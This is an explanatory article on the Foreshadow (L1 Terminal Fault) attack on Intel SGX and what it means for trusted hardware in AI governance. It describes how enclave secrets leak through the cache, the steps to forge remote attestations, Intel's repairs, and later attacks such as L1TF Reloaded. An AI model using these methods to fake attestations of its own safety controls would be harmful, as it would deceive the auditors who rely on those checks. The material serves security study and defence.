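# Foreshadow (L1 Terminal Fault) and the reliability of trusted hardware for AI governance

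## What an SGX enclave promises and how it proves itself

Foreshadow, an attack on Intel processors that became public in August 2018, broke Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions). SGX sets aside protected regions of memory, called enclaves, whose contents should stay secret even from the computer's owner. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted cryptographic keys from enclaves written by Intel and used them to forge the signed statements that show outsiders what software a processor is running. People who work on AI governance still cite the attack because several of their proposals rely on this kind of hardware to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft or to check what a data center computes. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes potential supporters of such proposals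 who repeat the mantra "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel" because they fear looking naive about security.

### Secret code on a stranger's computer

Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, call the problem SGX addresses secure remote computation, which means running software on a machine that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some assurance that this party can't read the data or tamper with the work. Anyone who rents a cloud server has a mild form of this problem. The server's operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. So can the hypervisor, which the cloud company controls and uses to divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. Encryption protects data on the way to the server and on its disks, but an ordinary program has to decrypt the data to compute on it.

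Fully homomorphic encryption is a purely mathematical solution in which the server computes on data that stays encrypted throughout. Costan and Devadas judged its overhead impractical, and in 2026 Gloria Z found that researchers still agreed special hardware was more practical for running AI models privately. This hardware is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to stop even whoever controls the machine from reading or altering the code and data inside it.

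SGX is a TEE that protects part of a single program. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. Users upload encrypted images and send the decryption keys only to the enclave, which contains the code that decrypts each image, processes it and encrypts the result. Everything else, such as the code that receives and stores uploads, stays outside. Keeping the enclave small matters because the user has to trust everything in it. Intel's engineers set out a security model in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), in which the user relies only on the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. Together, these parts are called the trusted computing base.

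SGX protects enclave data stored outside the processor, in the separate chips that hold most of a computer's memory. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that an engine in the processor encrypts enclave data before it leaves and attaches an authentication code. Intel designed this so that someone probing the wires to memory would see only ciphertext, and the processor would detect if anyone altered the data or replaced it with an old copy.

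Data inside the processor is in plaintext, because the cores cannot compute on ciphertext. The engine authenticates and decrypts each piece before it enters the on-chip caches. After that, only an access rule protects an enclave's secrets from other software on the same chip. When code outside the enclave tries to read enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value, 0xFF (a byte with all eight bits set to one), instead of raising an error. It silently ignores attempts to write. Intel calls this behavior "abort page semantics." The rule applies to the operating system as well as to ordinary programs. In documentation quoted by Van Bulck and colleagues, Intel promised that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave" at any privilege level.

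SGX's design assumes a hostile operating system but still lets it manage memory, including enclave memory. The operating system decides which pages (4-kilobyte blocks) an enclave gets, and when protected memory runs short, it can have the processor move pages to ordinary memory in encrypted form and bring them back later. It can also interrupt an enclave while it is running, in which case the processor saves the contents of its registers inside the enclave and wipes the registers before handing over control.

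### The chain of trust

A remote user cannot see any of this. The machine's owner might load a different program into the enclave or merely simulate an enclave. SGX therefore needs a way to show, over a network, that particular code is running on a real SGX processor.

An enclave's proof of identity begins with measurement. While the operating system loads the enclave, the processor logs each page's contents, relative position and security flags. It also computes a SHA-256 hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the log does. When loading ends, the processor fixes this value, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE. A second value, MRSIGNER, is a hash of the public key of the enclave's signer, normally its developer. Two versions of the same program will have different MRENCLAVE values but can share an MRSIGNER. The untrusted operating system does the loading and can read everything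 the enclave contains at the start, so SGX software ships without secrets and receives them only after it has proved its identity.

Each SGX processor leaves the factory with a master secret that only its key-derivation hardware can read. Code in an enclave can use the EGETKEY instruction to combine this secret with the enclave's identity and produce a key. The enclave can always get the same key again on the same chip, but a different enclave or a different chip produces a different key.

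This makes sealing possible. An enclave loses its memory when its program exits, so it seals any data it will need later by encrypting it and storing the ciphertext on the ordinary disk. Anati and colleagues describe two policies for choosing the key. A key based on MRENCLAVE is available only to that exact enclave, which suits data that should become unreadable once someone finds a bug in the code. A key based on MRSIGNER is also available to the same developer's other enclaves, so a new version can read data that an old version stored. A version number prevents the old version from reading data that the new one stores.

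The last link is remote attestation: a signed statement from the chip that lets a distant party check which software runs on genuine hardware. An enclave first executes an instruction, EREPORT, which produces a report containing its two identities and 256 bits of data of its own choosing. The processor authenticates the report with a key that only one other enclave on the same chip can derive. That is fine for two enclaves on one machine, but useless to an outsider, who has no access to the key. So Intel wrote a special enclave, the quoting enclave, to act as a kind of notary. It checks reports from its neighbors and signs them with the attestation key, a private key whose signatures anyone with the matching public key can verify. The exchange runs roughly like this:

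1. The remote verifier sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The enclave generates a temporary public key, hashes it together with its response to the challenge, and places the hash in the report's 256-bit field.
3. The untrusted program around the enclave carries the report to the quoting enclave, which checks it and signs it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value it expects for the software, and confirms that the hash matches the temporary key and its own challenge.
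5. If everything agrees, the verifier encrypts its secrets with the temporary key and sends them to the enclave.

The signature can be trusted only if the quoting enclave alone has the attestation key. The quoting enclave seals that key and stores it on disk, as any other enclave would, so attestation depends on the same protected memory as the rest of SGX.

With an ordinary signature scheme, every service that verified a machine's signatures could recognize the machine and track it. To prevent this, Intel originally used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each machine in a group holds its own private key, but a single public key verifies every member's signatures. According to Intel, a signature carries no information about which private key made it. The verifier learns that a genuine SGX machine signed, and in the fully anonymous mode it cannot tell whether two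 signatures came from the same machine. Intel grouped processors by type and firmware version, with millions in each group. But a verifier also cannot identify signatures made with a stolen key, at least until Intel revokes the key. Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025, and SGX now supports only attestation with ECDSA, a standard elliptic-curve signature.

### Addresses, caches and discarded work

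Each program uses its own set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses using a page table that the operating system writes. Each entry in the table gives the physical location of one page, along with some permission bits. One bit reserves the page for the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Another, the "present" bit, marks whether the entry currently points to a page in memory. The operating system clears this bit when, for example, it has moved the page to disk. If a program then tries to access the page, the processor raises a page fault, an exception that stops the program and transfers control to the operating system. With SGX, the operating system still manages the page tables, including those for enclaves, but the processor adds its own checks.

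Fetching data from memory is slow relative to a processor's speed, so processors keep recently used data in caches. Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* describes a typical Intel chip of the early 2010s. Each of its four cores has a 32-kilobyte L1 data cache, the smallest and fastest, and a 256-kilobyte L2 cache. All four cores share a 6-megabyte L3 cache. Data moves between the caches in 64-byte lines. While an enclave runs, the data it has just used sits unencrypted in the L1 data cache.

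A program can infer what is in a cache by timing its own reads. Yarom and Falkner introduced a technique called Flush+Reload that uses this to detect what another program has read. The attacker evicts a chosen line from all the caches, waits, then reads the line and counts processor cycles. The read is fast if another program has used the line since the eviction, and slower if the data has to come from memory. On their test machine, nearly every read from the L1 cache took 44 cycles and over 98% of reads from memory took between 270 and 290, so a threshold of 120 cleanly separated the two. By watching which parts of a shared encryption program a victim used, they recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of a secret key from a single signature or decryption, even when attacker and victim were in separate virtual machines.

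A side channel leaks information through timing or some other physical trace while the access rules hold. SGX does not protect against side channels, and researchers had used them against enclaves before 2018. Those attacks depended on weaknesses in the enclave's own code, so there was still hope that careful programming would be enough. But Costan and Devadas, who reviewed the gaps in SGX's guarantees before Foreshadow, concluded that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation."

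Foreshadow also relies on transient execution. A modern processor starts later instructions before earlier ones finish, holds the results in a buffer, and commits them in the program's original order. If an earlier instruction causes a fault, or the processor guessed wrong about which way the program would go, it discards the later results. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) calls the discarded instructions transient. They leave registers and memory unchanged, but any data they pulled into the caches stays there.

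In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) showed the effect with a toy program. Its first line raises an exception, so its second line should never run. The second line reads from an array of 256 pages, one for each possible value of a byte, at the position *data* × 4096. They ran the program with *data* set to 84, then timed a read from every page. Only the read from page 84 was fast. The processor had run the second line ahead of time and discarded the result, but the data it had read from page 84 was still in the cache, so anyone who could time the reads could tell which page it was.

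Meltdown used the toy program's trick to steal a value the attacker didn't already know. Operating systems at the time mapped the kernel's memory into every program's address space and relied on the permission bit to keep programs out. A Meltdown attacker reads a kernel address. The read will fault, but on vulnerable processors the fault takes effect only when the instruction completes, and by then later instructions have received the real byte and used it to touch one of the 256 pages. Lipp and colleagues extracted memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. The attack fails against an enclave because the processor returns 0xFF for the forbidden read instead of raising a fault. The later instructions also receive 0xFF, so the attacker finds page 255 in the cache whatever the secret was. According to the website for the later Foreshadow attack, SGX had until then seemed resilient to Meltdown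 and related attacks.

### What AI developers and auditors want from it

An AI developer can use a TEE to keep model weights secret in a data center it does not own. The developer sends encrypted weights and releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation from the hardware there. The operator can then run the model without being able to copy it. SGX is a poor fit for this because early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Current designs combine confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual machine (mainly Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP), with AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100 that have their own confidential mode and attestation chain.

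The other use is proving to an outsider what a chip ran. Gloria Z imagines a treaty auditor who can request attestations from all of a company's deployments. The auditor could compare the measurements with those of software already reviewed, and so confirm that a service runs with the required safety filters and logging without having to see users' conversations.

Keeping weights secret requires that nobody can read protected memory. Proving to an auditor which program ran requires this too, even if the program itself is not secret. The auditor's evidence is a signature, and anyone who can read the signing key out of protected memory can sign whatever they like.

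## How Foreshadow reads an enclave and forges its attestation

Foreshadow lets an attacker read enclave memory but not write to it, and reading was enough for Van Bulck and colleagues to forge attestations. An enclave's keys, like all the data it uses, pass through the processor's L1 data cache in plaintext, where the attacker can read them. One of those keys decrypts the attestation key. The attack runs entirely in software, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the hardware.

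### The check that a failed translation skips

Ordinary code that reads enclave memory gets the dummy value 0xFF, which is why Meltdown failed against SGX. The processor substitutes this value at the end of address translation. It first uses the page table to translate the program's virtual address into a physical one. If the program runs in a virtual machine, a second table controlled by the hypervisor translates the result again. The processor does the SGX check last, testing whether the physical address belongs to an enclave and whether the requesting code may access it.

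Foreshadow makes the translation fail before the SGX check runs, because the processor aborts a translation immediately when the "present" bit in the page table entry is clear. Intel calls this a terminal fault, and it named the flaw that Foreshadow exploits L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF). The program eventually gets a page fault, but before then the processor uses the physical address still in the entry to search the L1 cache. If the cache holds data from that address, later instructions receive the real contents and can compute with them until the processor discards their work.

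Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow-NG*, relate this to how the L1 cache finds data. Each cache line carries a tag with the physical address its contents came from. The processor can use part of the virtual address to narrow the search to a few lines before it finishes the translation. It then compares the tags on those lines to find a match. Weisse and colleagues hypothesize that Intel ran this comparison in parallel with the translation to save time, so that a matching tag releases the data regardless of the result of the remaining checks.

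Weisse and colleagues admit that this explanation is partly guesswork, because Intel publishes little about how its processors work internally. The leak itself is well established. On an Intel i7-6820HQ processor, they read cached data from ordinary memory pages after either clearing the present bit or setting any of 11 reserved bits in the page table entry.

An attacker who controls the operating system also controls the page tables and can clear the present bit. An ordinary program that hosts an enclave can do it too, because the enclave occupies part of the program's address space and the program can revoke access to its own pages with a standard system call. Van Bulck and colleagues verified that this call clears the present bit. They also found a method that does not require clearing the bit. The attacker writes a second enclave and maps the victim's memory into it. The processor rejects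 the mapping, but the rejection has the same effect as a terminal fault.

### Extracting one byte

To prepare, the attacker sets aside an array of 256 slots, one for each possible value of a byte. Each slot is 4 kilobytes long, so the whole array takes up a megabyte. The wide spacing is there because of the prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data a program is likely to want next. If the slots were close together, the prefetcher could load neighbors of the right one and spoil the measurement. The extraction then has three phases:

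1. The attacker gets the secret into the L1 cache, for example by letting the enclave run until it uses the secret.
2. The attacker clears the present bit for the page that contains the secret, flushes all 256 slots from the caches and tries to read the secret. The read is going to fault, but later instructions have already received the byte. They multiply it by 4,096 and read the array at that position.
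3. The processor discards those instructions and raises the page fault. The attacker's program catches the fault, then times a read from every slot.

Suppose the secret byte is 65, the ASCII code for A. The discarded instructions read the array 65 × 4,096 = 266,240 bytes from its start, where slot 65 begins. The processor throws away the result, but the data from slot 65 stays in the cache. When the attacker times a read of each slot, slot 65 is fast and the other 255 are slow, so the byte was 65.

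The attacker then moves on to the next byte, so reading a 128-bit key takes 16 rounds and reading a full page takes 4,096. Van Bulck and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant changes to the array-and-timing part could decide whether the attack worked. They also developed several optional noise-reduction techniques that rely on control of the operating system.

### Getting the secret into the cache

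Van Bulck and colleagues consistently found that the attack could read a secret only if it was already in the L1 cache. A secret that was only in a larger cache or in main memory never reached the discarded instructions. This restriction seems serious because a 32-kilobyte L1 cache holds only eight pages and new data keeps displacing old, but the researchers presented three ways around it in their conference talk on *Foreshadow*.

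The attacker can interrupt the enclave just after it has used the secret, while the data it was working on is still in the cache. SGX-Step, a tool that three of the researchers published in 2017, can pause an enclave when it accesses a chosen page, or even after a single instruction. The interrupt also exposes the enclave's register contents, because the processor saves a copy of them in enclave memory, where Foreshadow can read it.

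An attacker can also read the enclave's data while the enclave is still running by using Hyper-Threading, an Intel feature that makes one physical core behave like two logical cores. Both logical cores share an L1 cache, so if the enclave runs on one, the attacker's program can run on the other and read the data as the enclave uses it.

The third method uses the operating system's ability to move enclave pages to ordinary memory and back. Van Bulck and colleagues noticed that when the processor decrypts a returning page, it leaves all 4 kilobytes in the L1 cache as plaintext. A malicious operating system can therefore move a page out, bring it straight back and read it with Foreshadow, and repeat this for every page to get the whole enclave. Moving pages out and back is a normal part of SGX, and the enclave doesn't have to execute anything.

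This is a large part of what set Foreshadow apart from earlier attacks on SGX. SGXPectre, another transient-execution attack from 2018, works only if the victim's code contains certain vulnerable instruction sequences, so in theory a developer can defend against it by removing them. Foreshadow doesn't depend on flaws in the victim's code and, according to the researchers' website, works even against an enclave whose code is "perfect." The attacker doesn't need to know what the code is, either. By combining page reloading with SGX-Step, an attacker who controls the operating system can copy an enclave's entire memory and registers at any point in its execution.

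Reloading pages requires control of the operating system, but the basic attack does not. Van Bulck and colleagues could run it entirely as an ordinary program. They concluded that SGX at the time could not protect an enclave even from unprivileged attackers, such as other customers on the same cloud server, although its designers had promised protection from the most privileged software on the machine.

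Schwarzl, Schuster and colleagues later argued in *Speculative Dereferencing* that the restriction to the L1 cache was never a limitation in practice. Earlier researchers had seen Meltdown leak data from the L3 cache and attributed this to the prefetcher, while Van Bulck and colleagues saw no such effect with Foreshadow. Schwarzl and colleagues traced the effect to the operating system's kernel. During a system call, the processor can wrongly predict where the kernel's code will jump next, and the instructions it runs by mistake may read from an address that the attacker has left in a register. That read pulls data from the L3 cache into the L1 cache, where Foreshadow can read it. Schwarzl and colleagues demonstrated the attack on virtual machines. Against an enclave, it would add little for an attacker who controls the operating system, since that attacker can already reach everything in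 the enclave by reloading pages.

### From a sealing key to a forged attestation

Van Bulck and colleagues then attacked the enclaves that Intel wrote to run SGX. These were about as well defended as enclaves could be. Intel's programmers knew SGX in detail, nobody had found an obvious security flaw in the enclaves, and their code erases sensitive data as soon as it can.

Erasing a key promptly does little to protect it if an attacker can pause the program first. An appendix to the *Foreshadow* talk shows how this applies to a key in the launch enclave, which controls whether other enclaves may start. The enclave derives the key into a temporary buffer, copies it to a second buffer and wipes the first. It then uses the key to authenticate a launch token, which permits another enclave to start, and wipes the second buffer. The key is in plaintext only briefly, but an attacker with SGX-Step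 can stop the enclave during that time and read it.

The researchers checked that the keys they had extracted were correct by using them. According to the paper's abstract, they launched "rogue production enclaves" and forged both local and remote attestations. (In local attestation, one enclave identifies itself to another on the same chip.) Forging a remote attestation took several steps, because the quoting enclave keeps its attestation key on disk in sealed form:

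1. They used Foreshadow to read the quoting enclave's sealing key while it was in memory.
2. With the sealing key, they decrypted the stored file and obtained the machine's private attestation key.
3. They wrote a false statement containing whatever enclave measurement they liked, and signed it with the attestation key.
4. They submitted the result to Intel's attestation service, which approved it.

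In the Foreshadow demonstration, the remote party received a forged attestation that a genuine enclave was running. The code was running outside SGX, under the researchers' complete control.

An attacker with the attestation key can generate the temporary key, copy the expected measurement, include the verifier's random number and sign the result. Every check then succeeds, so even a careful verifier would not have caught the forgery and would have encrypted its secrets with the attacker's key.

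Van Bulck and colleagues describe how someone on the network path, such as the program that hosts the enclave, could use this to read and change everything a real enclave and its remote user send each other. For example, a user might send a private cryptocurrency key to what looks like a secure remote wallet. The attacker could also make up the results of a computation and present them as an enclave's work. The attacker doesn't need to run the victim enclave or understand its code in detail to do any of this.

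Sealed data is vulnerable in a similar way. The sealing key both encrypts and authenticates the data, so an attacker who steals it can decrypt an enclave's stored files, alter them and seal them again with a valid authentication code. SGX gives the enclave no way to detect the change, so the enclave will use the altered data the next time it loads the file.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly break the integrity of enclave memory. A genuine enclave on a vulnerable machine still runs the code it loaded with, and Foreshadow can't change a value in it while it runs. The researchers also extracted only keys that the processor derives or that enclaves store, not the master secret built into each chip. The first limit does little to reassure a remote user, because even if the enclave is running correctly, the user can no longer tell whether there is an enclave at all.

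### One key for any number of fake machines

Intel's choice of signature scheme made a stolen signing key more damaging. At the time, SGX used EPID, whose signatures show only that some member of a large group signed. Under an ordinary scheme, a verifier could notice that many supposedly separate machines were signing with the same key, and refuse it.

An attacker can therefore copy one stolen key into any number of SGX simulators, which are programs that imitate an SGX processor but protect nothing. The simulators' attestations look like those of any genuine machine in the group. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that the leak of even one key "jeopardizes the trustworthiness of the entire SGX ecosystem."

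*Foreshadow* says in its abstract that the extracted attestation keys "affect millions of devices." A leaked key can affect devices that nobody attacked, because a verifier who knew that one key in a group had leaked would have reason to doubt every signature from the group.

Intel could revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft, and the researchers think a victim would be unlikely to notice. Foreshadow leaves no trace in typical log files. Installing a malicious driver might leave one, but an attacker with full control of the machine could probably edit the log afterward. Thieves who kept quiet and used a key sparingly might have been able to keep using it for a long time.

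### Discovery and the authors' own assessment

Two teams found the flaw independently. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed the attack and notified Intel on January 3, 2018. A second group reported the same vulnerability on January 23, while the first report was still confidential. Its members came from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and the Australian research organization Data61. The teams published together that August.

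Outsiders were still describing SGX as safe from this kind of attack after Intel had received both reports. The researchers' talk quotes a February 2018 *International Business Times* article that said enclaves "remain protected and completely secure."

Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all its SGX-enabled Core processors of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its Atom processors with SGX. Its engineers also identified L1TF as the root cause and found that the flaw also exposed the memory of operating systems and other virtual machines on the same server.

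The researchers' statements about what they had shown can look contradictory. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, they wrote that the attack "undermines the very essence of the SGX security guarantees." But in the 2018 paper, they blamed a mistake in how Intel had built its processors and denied that the attack discredited the design of SGX or of TEEs in general. Anjuna, a company that sells tools for running software in SGX, quoted this passage on its blog as a silver lining. The researchers added in the paper that they still saw as much value as before in the protection model, under which an enclave is safe even from more privileged software.

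Because of the leak, no affected processor gave its users the protection that Intel's documentation promised. But SGX's rules don't require a processor to pass on cached data after a failed translation, so Intel could build a chip that followed the same rules without leaking data this way.

The defense of the design is weaker for attestation. Intel chose to keep the attestation key in an enclave, behind the same protection the key was supposed to attest to, and to make its signatures anonymous. Any other bug that exposed the quoting enclave's memory would therefore have led to forged attestations too. Van Bulck and colleagues made this criticism themselves in 2019, writing of the "brittleness of the current SGX design," in which one failure of secrecy causes a cascade of others. On the last slide of the 2018 talk, they had advised designers of future TEEs to avoid a single point of failure.

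## Intel's repairs and what they left open

L1TF also exposed memory outside SGX, through two variants that Weisse and colleagues call Foreshadow-NG, for "next generation." One lets an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, and the other lets a virtual machine read memory belonging to the hypervisor or to another customer's virtual machine. Intel could not repair all of this without help from operating system developers, cloud companies and computer makers. Cloud companies left one gap open to preserve speed, which made a working attack possible in 2025.

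### Beyond enclaves

A program that attacks the kernel can't write page table entries itself, so it relies on the values the operating system leaves in them. After the operating system clears an entry's present bit, it can use the other bits to store anything, such as the page's location on disk. A vulnerable processor treats the stored value as a physical address. If the L1 cache holds data from that address, the program can read it the same way Foreshadow reads an enclave. The attacker doesn't choose the address, so success depends partly on luck, although an entry for one of the larger page sizes can expose up to a gigabyte.

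A virtual machine has much more control because it writes its own page tables. Hypervisors let it put any address in them because the second translation is supposed to confine it. A terminal fault skips that translation, and the processor searches the L1 cache as if the virtual machine had supplied a real physical address. A malicious customer can therefore choose any physical address on the server and read the data stored there if it is in the cache.

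Operating system developers had only recently countered Meltdown by removing kernel memory from each program's address space. Weisse and colleagues point out that this defense could not stop Foreshadow-NG, which reads physical memory outside the attacker's address space.

### What each repair blocks

According to Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018), the attack works only if the secret is in the L1 cache, the attacker can run code on the same core, and the attacker has a page table entry that points to the secret. Each repair for existing processors removes one of these conditions.

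Intel couldn't rely on safer page tables to protect enclaves, because the operating system writes those tables and SGX is designed to protect enclaves even from a malicious operating system. Instead, Intel updated the processor's microcode, its low-level internal code, to flush the L1 cache whenever an enclave exits. An attacker who interrupts an enclave just after it has used a key now finds the cache empty. The instructions that move enclave pages in and out of protected memory also flush the cache before they finish, which blocks the page-reloading trick.

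Flushing the cache on exit doesn't protect the enclave while it is running, when Hyper-Threading can let an attacker's program share the cache. Intel left verifiers to judge this risk. Attestations from a patched machine show whether Hyper-Threading is on, and a verifier can reject the machine if it is. The processor also derives different keys depending on whether Hyper-Threading is on. If an enclave seals data with it off, the machine's owner can't turn it on later and have the enclave load the same secrets beside an attacker's program.

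Intel states that the microcode fully protects enclaves from L1TF when Hyper-Threading is off, and that some risk remains when it is on. Weisse and colleagues had not yet tested whether their Hyper-Threading attack still worked on a patched machine. Turning Hyper-Threading off slows the whole computer, not just its enclaves. Intel had advertised performance gains of up to 30% from the feature, though the real figure depends on the program. Weisse and colleagues doubted that a company could persuade many consumers to turn it off in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

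To protect the kernel, operating systems changed what they leave in page table entries. Weisse and colleagues give the example of a processor that supports 36-bit physical addresses, enough for 64 gigabytes, in a machine with at most 16 gigabytes of memory. Suppose an entry points to address 0x1000. When the operating system clears the present bit, it also sets the top two address bits, 34 and 35:

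0xC00000000 + 0x1000 = 0xC00001000

The new address is just above 48 gigabytes, while the machine's memory ends at 0x3FFFFFFFF, just below 16 gigabytes. The processor still searches the L1 cache after the fault, but no line can match the new address. To use the page again, the operating system clears the two extra bits and sets the present bit. This method gives up some address space, since the machine can't store secret data in the top quarter of the range. For entries that contain only zeros, Intel advised keeping a page with no secret data at physical address zero.

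Hypervisors can't use this repair against a malicious virtual machine that writes its own page table entries, so they have to keep secrets out of the cache instead. The new microcode added a command that flushes only the L1 cache, which a hypervisor can run each time it hands control to a virtual machine. Hyper-Threading again needs a separate defense. With core scheduling, the hypervisor never runs virtual machines from different trust domains on the same physical core at the same time, even if that leaves one of the two logical cores idle.

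This still lets the hypervisor run beside a malicious virtual machine. *Rain*, a paper by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a stricter version that pauses the neighboring logical core whenever the hypervisor takes over. They call the slowdown major. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit the short time the hypervisor spends running beside a virtual machine. Neither Amazon nor Google used the stricter version on the servers that the researchers tested.

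Processors with corrected silicon indicate the fix with a status bit, so software can skip the L1TF defenses. *SoK*, a review of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists Intel's Skylake, Kaby Lake and original Coffee Lake chips as vulnerable to Foreshadow, and the Coffee Lake Refresh chips of 2018 and later generations as unaffected. But the newer chips had other leaks. Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, the two newest generations in the review, were unaffected by the memory leaks that researchers found between 2018 and 2020, but they were the only two vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak in 2022, which also exposed enclave memory.

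### Restoring trust in attestation

Stopping the leak was not enough to make attestation trustworthy again, because an attacker might already have an attestation key and an unpatched machine could keep leaking new ones. Intel responded with TCB recovery, its procedure for restoring trust in the trusted computing base (TCB) after a flaw.

The microcode update raised a security version number that the processor uses when it derives keys, which gave each patched machine new sealing and attestation keys. A processor can derive keys for its current version and earlier ones but not later ones, so an enclave on a patched machine can still open its old files, while an unpatched machine can't produce the new keys. Intel's attestation service marked unpatched machines as out of date, so a cautious verifier could refuse them. The update could not protect old files if an attacker had already copied both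 the files and their sealing key.

Several parties had to act before this worked. Intel wrote the microcode, but computer and motherboard makers had to test it and package it in a BIOS update for each product. The machine's owner then had to install the update. An operating system can also load microcode, and Microsoft released the L1TF patch for Windows within seven days. But on machines that used Intel's original EPID attestation, Windows loaded the microcode too late during startup to change the version number, so a machine patched only through Windows still counted as out of date. Each company that relied on enclaves also had to decide whether to turn away customers with old firmware.

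To measure the manufacturers' part of the delay, Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for the patches to six SGX vulnerabilities, including L1TF. HP's median delay after public disclosure was 25 days, Lenovo's was 125, and the median manufacturer's was 52. These figures are optimistic because the researchers assumed that every product that could get a patch had received one by the end of the survey, and because they measured the time until a patch became available, not until anyone installed it.

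CyberLink's PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, shows the risk of accepting out-of-date machines. CyberLink used enclaves to protect the discs' decryption keys but let out-of-date machines receive them, presumably to avoid losing customers who would never update a BIOS. Years after Intel's repair, van Schaik and colleagues ran Foreshadow on an unpatched laptop processor and extracted its attestation key, which they used to pass off a program running outside SGX as a genuine enclave. Intel had correctly labeled the processor as out of date, but CyberLink's server accepted it and sent the decryption keys. The researchers then played a disc on a Linux machine with no SGX.

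Intel can also be slow to complete repairs. It disclosed ÆPIC Leak and a related group of flaws by August 9, 2022, but did not plan to finish the TCB recovery for EPID machines until March 7, 2023. Two months after the disclosure, its attestation service still listed vulnerable machines as fully trusted. During this period, van Schaik and colleagues bought a server and joined the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep transactions private. Every participating enclave held the same master secret, which had not changed since the network launched private contracts in 2020. Their server passed attestation and received the secret, which they then extracted. Anyone who had done the same could have decrypted every private transaction in the network's history.

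After the researchers reported this, Intel brought the recovery forward to November 29 for some machines, but for popular servers and desktops it came only in January 2023. The Secret Network switched to a new master secret, which protected future transactions, but nobody could make the old ones private again.

Intel has since made some updates easier. On newer systems, an operating system can shut down all enclaves, update the microcode and version number, and restart the enclaves without a new BIOS. Fixes for other flaws still require one. According to its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, Intel publishes, on the day it discloses a flaw, new reference data for judging machines, but verifiers get that data twelve months later unless they request the "early" version. For the flaws Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026, the default data changes on February 10, 2027. Until then,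 a verifier using the default setting can treat a machine without the fixes as up to date.

### One certificate per machine

With the ECDSA attestation that replaced EPID, Intel issues each machine its own certificate for its attestation key. A stolen key is easier to contain because every simulator that uses it has to present the same certificate, which Intel can revoke without casting doubt on millions of other machines. A verifier can also keep a list of the machines it expects and refuse the rest.

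The certificate doesn't prevent forgery before someone notices the theft. A verifier gains little from it if it accepts any genuine Intel machine and never compares certificates. Sometimes a single forgery is enough to do the damage, as it would have been against the Secret Network.

### New attacks on repaired machines

In 2020, a team that included two of the Foreshadow researchers published SGAxe, which extracted attestation keys from Intel's genuine quoting enclave on a machine with the Foreshadow repairs. It built on CacheOut, an attack that van Schaik and colleagues explain pushes data out of the cache into small buffers inside the processor, where a different flaw exposes it. As with Foreshadow, the attacker can reload enclave pages to choose what to steal. TCB recovery had replaced the keys that Foreshadow could have exposed, but the new keys were in the same kind of enclave, so one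 new leak was enough to reach them. Intel released another round of microcode.

In 2025, Hertogh and colleagues rented virtual machines from Google and Amazon and exploited L1TF again, in an attack they call L1TF Reloaded. It uses the gap that core scheduling leaves around the hypervisor. To make the hypervisor load another customer's data into the L1 cache, they used a common piece of code that checks whether an index is within an array and then reads the array at that position.

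The attacker first sends many valid indexes, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then sends one far outside the array. Before the check finishes, the processor fetches whatever is at that distant address, then discards the result. Programmers had treated such code as fairly harmless because it doesn't pass the value on to the attacker. But the value is now in the L1 cache, and the attacker's program on the neighboring logical core can read it using L1TF. The hypervisor flushes the cache only when it returns to the virtual machine, which is too late. Core scheduling even helps the attack, because it reliably places the attacker's two virtual processors on the same physical core.

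This method let the researchers read about one byte per second. They followed pointers through the hypervisor's memory to find a target virtual machine, then its web server, and finally the server's private TLS key, which proves a website's identity. On mostly idle Google servers, 25 of 28 attempts succeeded, taking 14.2 hours on average. Under heavy load, all ten attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. Finding the array in physical memory took most of the time, and could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. Neither company's monitoring detected anything during several months of experiments.

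The researchers attacked their own virtual machines, on physical servers that no other customers used. Both companies had given permission, and confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000.

On Amazon's servers the same attack revealed only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon had removed customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so the attacker couldn't trick the hypervisor into loading it. Google deployed a similar defense, called address space isolation, after the researchers reported the attack, and Linux developers fixed the code it used. Google had tried to remove all such code from the hypervisor years earlier but missed this instance, so Amazon's approach looks more reliable than trying to find every vulnerable piece of code.

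L1TF Reloaded shows that a flaw can still matter after the known attacks stop working. VUSec, the research group behind the attack, calls the earlier defenses "spot mitigations" because they left the root cause in place. The attack doesn't show that Intel's repair for enclaves failed, because it targeted ordinary virtual machines rather than SGX enclaves and needs one of the older processors. SGX users with Hyper-Threading on accept a related risk, but their attestations at least report it, while ordinary cloud customers get no such warning.

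### The end of SGX

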